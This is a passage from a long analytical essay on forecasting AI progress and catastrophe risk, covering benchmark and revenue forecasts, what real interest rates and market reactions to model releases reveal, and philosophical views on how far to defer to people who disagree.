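| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts' baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
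| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Todd, who was more optimistic than most LEAP panellists, expected FrontierMath scores to reach only 32% by the end of 2026, less than models had achieved by the end of 2025. The AI Digest group had forecast the 2025 score almost exactly. But within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict next year's test scores and still think the tests have little to do with AGI.

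### The record of people who disagreed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worry about AI progress, made the best-known bet on it. Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities to jump abruptly, while Christiano expected steadier progress that people could see coming. In early 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

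Yudkowsky won, and the result favours his view by at least 2 to 1. On this evidence alone, an observer who had thought the two men equally credible should now think there is about a two-in-three chance that Yudkowsky has the better model of progress. But both men thought gold unlikely, and Christiano's figure was close to the tournament specialists' 8.6%. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, which the systems that reached gold in 2025 failed to solve.

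A forecaster can get a single question right by luck, so a long list of predictions is more informative. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, two of them graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below their prediction of 85%.

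When authors grade themselves, they make choices that affect the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that averaging over single predictions instead of categories would have raised their February figure to 75%. Coding time horizons were on pace with the curve they had intended to publish, but at only 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve they published. The scenario was too fast on most measures, but most researchers' forecasts were too slow by a larger margin. A harder problem is that only the first and least surprising part of the scenario could be graded. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's speed, the leap to superintelligence would be delayed to between late 2027 and mid-2029, but only if the leap follows from the earlier steps, which sceptics dispute.

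These forecasters have also revised their dates quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. All of the forecasters now expect AI to surpass teams of the best human researchers in 2027. That date rests on a rough estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

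OpenAI made a similar prediction about its own work in 2025, when it set the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met the goal. However, OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result, and "intern" can be interpreted in many ways. It later reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

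People who expect a lot from AI have also made conspicuously wrong predictions. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about superintelligence, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Only one of the site's five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold, came true. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which makes forecasters look worse than they are. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly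 too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that events they expected within six months took between six and 18.

Predictions that progress would stall have done worse over the same period. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was hitting a wall. His defenders can say he was disputing that bigger models alone would be enough, and that later progress also depended on new training methods and letting models reason for longer. But in July 2025 he dismissed a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", and little more than a year later AI had solved a Millennium problem. Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, once thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but has since abandoned that view.

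Experts do not always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published several years later, they were about right overall. In a later forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. A funder who had shifted every expert forecast toward faster progress would have made some of these errors worse.

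### From test scores to the economy and catastrophe

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record than forecasts about test scores. The AI Digest respondents were nearly right about several benchmarks, but they expected half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expects powerful AI but slow economic change could therefore still be right, even if she badly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics.

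This is partly because benchmarks use well-defined problems with clear answers. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose research tasks come with quick feedback, unlike work on a company codebase with millions of lines. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis may not show that a model can do other kinds of work. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

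The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how soon AI becomes very powerful and on what happens when it does, and a forecaster's record on benchmarks is evidence only about the first. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP medians for catastrophe of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 4%. If the events of 2026 raise that chance to 75%, her estimate rises to 8%. Correcting a large error about speed has doubled her estimate, but she can still think that someone who gives 50% is far too pessimistic about what powerful AI would do.

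The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about which forecasters are right. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If none happens by then, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a probability only about a third of a percentage point higher than the specialists did. Only a catastrophe would strongly favor one group's forecast over the other's, and by then it would be too late to use the result.

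Forecasts about dangerous abilities are more useful because they can be checked sooner and are more closely related to the danger. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but overlooked how much it could help a novice with known ones. Epoch AI reports that superforecasters and biology experts in an earlier study also drastically underestimated this kind of help. These results are better evidence than any mathematics result that consensus estimates of danger are too low. However, they only concern what a model can do for an attacker, not how many attackers there are or whether other defences would stop them.

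### AI systems as forecasters

A lab that distrusts both its own staff and outside experts can now ask an AI for a forecast. Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions about current events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by summer 2026 the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July on a different set of questions.

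Some human forecasters were late to expect that AI would forecast well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) admits that a year earlier he doubted language models were the right tool for forecasting. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the question. So does Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts and complains of exaggerated claims for AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer cup. On 20 August a bot was leading, with two people behind it. When the cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

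Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events depend so much on chance. Near parity is consistent with their prediction, and only a clear AI lead would refute it. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks the next two years should show whether they were right.

Skill at forecasting elections doesn't make an AI reliable about the end of the century, for the same reason it doesn't make a superforecaster reliable. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China are to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. His movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. One system gave it 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander kept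 his own view because he decided the question was too unlike the ones on which the systems had proved themselves, but he conceded that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time he seriously disagreed with it.

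## What can market prices tell us about AI?

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so they have more reason than people who answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments to look for evidence and to avoid questions they don't understand. If most investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within a few decades, they would already be saving and borrowing differently, and prices would reflect it. Economists have looked for this mainly in long-term real interest rates, the returns that bonds pay above inflation. The US 10-year real rate has nearly doubled since the start of 2023, but on the standard theory it would be much higher if most investors expected a transformation soon.

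### What a price can reveal

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge that no single person has. Suppose people can trade a contract that pays $100 if a lab's new model causes serious harm within a year. An engineer who has watched the safeguards fail thinks the contract is worth $20, so she buys whenever it costs less, which pushes the price up. An insurer who has seen many frightening products turn out harmless thinks it is worth $1, so he sells whenever it costs more, which pushes the price down. If the price settles at $4, an outsider can read that as a probability of roughly 4% without knowing what either of them knows. Richer traders move the price further whether or not they know more, but traders who are often wrong tend to run out of money.

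Before she buys, the engineer should ask why anyone is willing to sell. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, under certain conditions, private information alone never leads rational people to trade. Suppose she offers $10 and the insurer accepts. She can infer that his evidence points to a value below $10, so she lowers her estimate. He sees that someone who works at the lab is keen to buy, so he raises his. Whatever one of them gains, the other loses, so once each has taken the other's willingness into account, they can't both expect a profit, and at least one of them will back out at any price.

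The proof assumes that the traders held the same beliefs before they saw their private evidence, that they have no other reason to trade, such as a need for insurance, and that everyone knows that everyone is rational. People trade constantly, so these conditions often fail, and a dissenter should find out which of them fails in her case. A pension fund that buys 30-year bonds because it will owe pensions in 30 years isn't betting against AGI, so its purchase is hardly evidence about AI. She has more reason to hesitate if a hedge fund that has studied AI companies for years bets against her. A lab's private test results give it an advantage on questions about its own model, but not on how fast the economy will grow.

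### The interest-rate argument

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People save to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for then and may prefer to borrow, and someone who expects to be dead by then has little reason to save either. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up.

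Economists summarise this reasoning in a formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly consumption growth that people expect, and δ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance each year that they won't live to see it. The symbol γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from one more dollar.

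Suppose δ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%. The real interest rate is then 3%, close to its present level. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises growth to more than 30% a year. If everyone expected 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If people instead expected 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction every year, δ would be 6% and the rate would be 8%.

Investors who are unsure will move the rate much less. A bond's price depends on the average value of its payment across all the futures buyers consider possible. The payment is worth little in a future where everyone is rich, so the ordinary futures dominate the average. The table uses the same values of δ and γ, and assumes that growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% five years from now.

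| Chance of the jump | 10-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

Interest rates are therefore a reasonable test of whether investors are confident that a transformation will come soon, but a poor test of whether they give it a small chance.

Market prices are an even worse test of the dispute over catastrophe. If the AI safety leaders' 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 referred entirely to extinction and were spread evenly over the years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to real interest rates. The LEAP experts' 5% would add less than 0.1 points, even if it also referred entirely to extinction. Long-term rates can move by the difference, about 0.3 points, in two months for reasons unrelated to AI.

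Some data also support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than data points. A larger comparison, using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, gave similar results. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

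### Where real interest rates stand

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument online in January 2023, the US 10-year real rate was 1.6%, up from below minus 1% in March 2022. They took these rates to mean that investors firmly rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years. They accepted that investors might be wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit.

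Sceptics soon used the same evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year, so someone certain of AGI in 2040 would have had no reason to expect a high one-year rate in 2023. The paper also cited a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which was better evidence.

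TIPS are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The 10-year real rate was 2.95% on 3 December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year real rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), and investors at an August auction received 2.973%.

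If low rates were evidence against transformative AI, this rise is some evidence for it. If the 10-year rate would still be 1.6% without AI, the rise matches about a one-in-six chance of the jump in the table. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole increase to AI expectations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports other causes, including a US budget deficit of about 6% of GDP, expected increases in central bank rates and the end of central banks' bond purchases.

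AI has also pushed interest rates up through ordinary corporate borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises rates whether or not the data centres ever transform the economy.

In March 2026, Halperin still thought that investors weren't expecting a transformation soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, he noted that the 30-year rate was 2.75%, high for recent decades but within the normal historical range. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth rather than 2% or 3%, but much easier to tell whether they expected growth above 10%. He saw no sign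 that they expected growth that fast with any confidence.

### When labs release new models

On this argument, rates should rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They found that long-term yields fell after the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and that the fall lasted about six weeks.

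To see whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those. Between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after it, yields fell by more than chance would easily explain, even allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over a window twice as long, the result was no longer statistically significant. They also sorted the releases by whether the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where it moved closer, and didn't clearly rise or fall around the others.

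In the standard theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. But the implied changes are hard to believe. If the whole effect came from extreme outcomes, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points after each release, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Unless other news kept raising that estimate between releases, it must have been at least 2.9% a year in November 2022. That amounts to more than a 50% chance over 30 years, which few investors can have believed. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

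The economist Caleb Maresca suggests that AI could enrich people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. In one of his models, according to a Blockworks newsletter, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In another, people race to buy a share of AI's future income, and interest rates rise. Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and that rates fall because these households save more of what they get. Other economists think faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

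Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. Because the two kinds of model use similar technology, investors may have been reacting to who would profit from AI rather than to how capable it was becoming. The pattern may also have had nothing to do with AI. However, Andrews and Farboodi's results were similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open.

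Until economists can explain these movements, a real rate near 3% is weaker evidence against a transformation than the formula suggests. If Maresca's first model is right, very fast growth could arrive without high interest rates.

### Where prices fail as a guide

A contract that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody will be alive to collect. Every other asset also becomes worthless if humanity goes extinct. Suppose two bonds pay out on the same day in 2050. A higher chance of extinction before then reduces the value of both in the same proportion, so we can't estimate that chance by comparing their prices. Only the overall level of interest rates could reflect it, and only if people who fear extinction save less. Many may not, because someone who thinks humanity has a 30% chance of going extinct by 2050 still has a 70% chance of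 needing a pension.

Investors also have little reason to consider harm to other people. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh argued that markets are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, because the benefits go to the whole world and to future generations. A government therefore shouldn't conclude from calm markets that the danger is small, since they show at most that investors don't expect to lose money from it.

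Even investors who are right about AI may be unable to wait for others to agree with them. Suppose an investor expects interest rates to rise sharply once people recognise what AI can do. She can borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and buy it back later at a lower price. In February 2026 the US government issued a 30-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of 2.473%, which implies a price of about $98 per $100 of face value. By August the yield was half a percentage point higher and the price was $88.32, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). She would have gained about 10% from the fall in price. But she would have owed the bond's lender about 3% for inflation and more than 1% in interest, though she could have earned interest on the cash from the sale. If yields hadn't moved, she would still have owed those payments, and she might have had to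 keep making them for ten years.

Yields can also fall while AI advances. The yield on ordinary 30-year US bonds fell from 5.664% on 5 October 2026 to 5.295% by 23 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Over those seven weeks, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet an investor betting on higher yields would have lost roughly 5%. If she had borrowed to hold a position ten times her capital, she would have lost about half of that capital. Few funds can survive many years of such losses, and clients may leave long before a fund is proved right. So investors who expect AGI in 2035 may have little influence on prices in 2026.

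Share prices respond more visibly to AI, but they are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. High share prices can also reflect ordinary commercial success. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July, which is about 0.3% of US GDP. It could grow tenfold and make their owners very rich without changing how most people live. Halperin thinks AI could plausibly lead to a boom like that of the late 1990s, with AI companies making a lot of money but economic growth staying far below 30%.

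Share prices may also move without any new facts. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers until consumer spending collapsed. It spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin saw this as a sign that investors look many years ahead, although he wasn't convinced by the essay's economics. If the essay caused the fall, investors were reacting to a story rather than to evidence. A dissenter can reasonably give less weight to price moves like this, but that applies equally to moves that support her view.

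### Whether dissenters have profited

People who bet in January 2023 that real interest rates would rise have been right so far. That doesn't show they were right about AI, since government deficits and central banks could have caused much of the rise.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more direct bet. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and he then started a hedge fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned about 6%. Outsiders can't calculate the fund's performance from its quarterly filings with the US regulator, which list many of its holdings but not its returns.

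A gain like that is some evidence that Aschenbrenner understood AI's prospects better than other investors. But six months is a short record, and a fund that concentrates on a few related companies can easily have a very good or very bad half-year. People also hear more about the funds that did well. If a hundred investors with unusual views about AI had each made a concentrated bet, a few would probably have had very large gains even if none of them knew anything special.

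The fund invested in companies that supply AI labs with chips, computing infrastructure and electricity. These companies do well when the labs spend heavily, whether or not the labs build AGI. The fund's gains therefore support Aschenbrenner's view that spending on AI would grow faster than other investors expected. They are much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive by 2027, and no evidence about the dangers he described in the same essay.

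## How far should you move towards people who disagree with you?

A dissenter can use surveys, forecasts and prices to learn what other people think, but she still has to decide how far to move towards their view. Philosophers have mostly studied the simplest case, in which two equally able people look at the same evidence and reach different answers. Most leading positions require each person to become less confident, at least in some cases. The positions differ on how much confidence each should lose, and on whether a person's own reasoning about the question can count as a reason to trust herself more than the other person.

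### Four views of peer disagreement

Suppose five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have been equally reliable in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. David Christensen, the philosopher who devised the case, concludes that both should consider the two answers about equally likely. They shouldn't settle on $44, because neither calculation supports it.

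The equal weight view extends this verdict to other disagreements between peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three claims: a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are wrong; that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right; and you can discount the peer's opinion only on grounds independent of the dispute. For example, you can discount it because she has had three glasses of wine, but not because the answer is $43.

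Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the view with a story about two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Each initially thinks the other is an equally good judge. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would be almost certain that she is the better judge, although she has never checked her answers against the results. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd, so he concludes that she wasn't entitled to be 70% confident. A lab would make the same mistake if it lowered its rating of outside experts each time they rejected its risk estimates, then cited those low ratings as a reason to ignore them.

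Defenders of the steadfast view think a person can reasonably keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that she may have an insight she can't put into words, so her peer hasn't seen all her evidence. Richard Feldman replies with an example in which two people look out of a window, and one seems to see the dean in the courtyard while the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience, but Feldman thinks both should start to doubt what they saw. Other steadfast philosophers say that the same evidence can justify more than one estimate. That is plausible for estimates of 20% and 25%, but hard to believe for 30% and 1%.

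Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes a middle position, the total evidence view, on which a reasonable estimate depends on the original evidence as well as on what peers made of it. He imagines two people whose evidence supports a probability of 30%. Both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and when they meet they split the difference. The equal weight view seems to make their 80% reasonable, despite both errors. A mathematician who has found a sound proof should lose some confidence if a colleague rejects it, because she can't be certain that she hasn't made a mistake. But a sound proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubt shouldn't reduce her confidence to 50%. If the whole profession independently rejects it, their opinions should count for much more.

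Kelly argues that bootstrapping refutes only a rule of always favouring your own judgement, which he also rejects. Elga thinks it refutes views like Kelly's too, since even the better judge of the horse races learns nothing about her own skill by comparing answers. Kelly's view is hard to apply because the person who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as the person who read it correctly. It is better at explaining who was reasonable than at guiding someone who can't tell whether she is the one who misread it.

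Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view allows you to stand firm if your belief was very strongly justified before you heard the disagreement. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, you needn't suspend judgment. You know that you are sober and sincere, and you know less about him, so the best explanation is that something is wrong with him. Christensen objects that strong justification isn't always enough. Suppose you have checked the numbers and are almost certain that a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost. If your friend checks them too and shouts "I won!", you should take that seriously. Nobody's estimate of AI risk is as secure as elementary arithmetic, so Lackey's exception is little help to a lab that puts the risk at 30% or a sceptic who puts it at 1%.

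### When a peer stops being a peer

Someone can be your peer before you hear their answer but not after you learn that they disagree with you. Suppose two forecasters each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions about AI correctly, and their mistakes are independent. One of them is 99% sure that a certain model can't copy itself to another company's computers, and when she is that sure, she is right 99% of the time. She then learns that the other forecaster disagrees, but not how sure he is. Her odds fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, so she should still be 92% sure. They were equally likely to be right before either of them answered, but she could already say that if he disagreed with her on this question, he would probably be wrong. If he turns out to be 99% sure as well, and is equally well calibrated, her confidence should fall to 50%.

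Elga uses this idea to explain why the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up every controversial opinion. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of it. So even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right. If she also ignores her reasoning about the related questions, Elga thinks she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. The equal weight view then doesn't require her to move towards Beth's position.

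People who argue about AI are often in the same position. A researcher may expect AI to surpass people within five years, think that training often gives it the wrong goals, and doubt that governments will react in time. She thinks a sceptic who rejects all three claims has poor judgment about AI, and he thinks the same of her. Both can follow Elga's rule and not move at all. But at least one of them is badly wrong, and the rule gives them no way to find out which. They need a test that both accept, such as forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Without one, it may be safest for them to treat each other as peers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if you can't tell which of two people is heavier, you should make the same decisions as if they weighed the same.

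### Aumann's theorem and different starting points

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of the same probability must be equal if they started with the same prior probabilities, updated them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if they haven't shown each other their evidence.

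Another person's estimate is evidence about what they know. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example from Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight and tells you that the first is heads. She privately tells another person that the second is heads. You each announce a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had heard "tails" would have announced zero, so you both move to 100%, even though your first estimates averaged 50%.

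Real people aren't perfect Bayesians, and they don't always report their estimates honestly. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have argued that weaker assumptions lead to much the same result, so two people who share a prior and keep disagreeing must be making a mistake somewhere. The usual reply is that people have different priors. Someone who starts from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived will expect more danger from AI than someone who starts from the many technologies that didn't kill everyone.

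In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson answered that people must also have beliefs about where their priors came from. Suppose a researcher starts near 30% because her first supervisor did, a sceptic starts near 1% because his did, and only chance decided which student went to which supervisor. She can't treat her prior as the better guide just because it is hers. Hanson showed that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. This standard is demanding because people have to reason about what they would have believed if they had been someone else. She can still argue that her supervisor knew more about AI, but then she needs evidence about the supervisors, and can't just say that she and the sceptic see the world differently.

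### Combining 30% and 1%

Suppose a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, outside experts put it at 1%, and the lab gives both estimates equal weight. The ordinary average is 15.5%. The lab could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 0.429 (30 to 70) and 0.0101 (1 to 99), so their geometric mean is 0.0658, or a probability of about 6.2%. If the lab's threshold for action is 10%, it would act on the ordinary average but not on the geometric mean.

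The ordinary average suits someone who thinks only one side understands the problem but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both sides have misread the same evidence, and that each is as likely to have overstated the odds tenfold as to have understated them tenfold. Each method has a weakness with very low estimates. If the experts lowered their estimate from 1% to one in a million, the ordinary average would fall only slightly, to 15%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.07%. A single expert who answered zero would bring the geometric mean to zero, whatever everyone else said.

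Neither method is right if the two sides have independent evidence, meaning that once we know whether a catastrophe is coming, one side's evidence doesn't help to predict the other's. Each side's estimate combines the probability it started from with what it has learned since. If both sides started from the same probability, the lab should count that probability once and both sets of evidence in full, by multiplying the two sides' odds and dividing by the odds they started from.

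| Probability both sides started from | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

If both sides started from 0.1%, both have found evidence of danger, so the combined estimate is higher than either of theirs. If they started from 50%, both have found reassurance, so the combined estimate is lower than either. If they started from 1%, the experts have learned nothing that changed their minds and should adopt the lab's 30%. In practice the two sides share some but not all of their evidence, so no formula gives the answer by itself. The lab should ask the experts where they started and what moved them, because the experts' 1% can be a reason to worry more or less depending on the answer.

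### A hundred experts with one source

Treating opinions as independent when they aren't can lead to enormous errors. Suppose 100 experts start with a 10% probability of catastrophe, read the same reassuring safety report and move to 1%. The report has divided each expert's odds by 11. A funder who also started at 10% and treated the experts' evidence as independent would divide its odds by 11 a hundred times, and conclude that a catastrophe was practically impossible. But there is only one report, so the funder should divide by 11 once and arrive at 1%. The other 99 experts provide further evidence only because they might have noticed a mistake in the report.

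Having many experts improves accuracy much less when their errors are even partly correlated. If *n* equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and so are 1,000.

Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. Even if the students were wise to believe their teachers, a student who believes something because her teacher does adds little evidence to the teacher's own opinion. Both sides of the AI debate probably have this problem. Many people who fear a catastrophe met the argument in the work of the same few writers, and many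 sceptics picked up their doubts from one another.

If you defer to others before reporting an estimate, your report is less useful to anyone combining estimates, because they will count some opinions more than once. Suppose one respected expert says 1%. Nine others would say 10% on their own reasoning, but they defer to her and report 2%. A survey would show a median of 2% and apparently solid agreement, when the median without deference would be 10%. The same thing can happen with high estimates if newcomers to AI safety adopt those of its leaders. You can't detect either problem from a survey that asks each person for only one number.

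### The dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky

Lewis, who trained as a doctor and went on to study catastrophic biological risks, argues for almost total deference. He thinks a person's estimate should match what an idealised consensus of experts would imply, with her own opinion counting no more than any equally qualified person's. He asks readers to imagine an outsider who knows only that Adam says 80%, Beatrice says 40%, and they are peers. The outsider should say 60%, and over thousands of such cases he would be more accurate than either of them. Lewis therefore thinks Adam should say 60% too. If Adam moved back towards 80% because of his own reasons, he would be counting them twice, because his original 80% already included them.

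Lewis also doubts that dissenters know when to dissent. Economists remain divided over whether minimum wages destroy jobs, even though they know the introductory argument that a new student may think settles the matter. Even the best contrarians he can think of are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than right. A funder could do well by investigating their ideas, as long as it didn't believe most of them.

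Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of deference in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He said that experts as a group are reliable when someone who spots their mistake can profit by correcting it, as in a stock market, and much less reliable when nobody can. For example, he thought that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, and that its governors had little to lose by being wrong.

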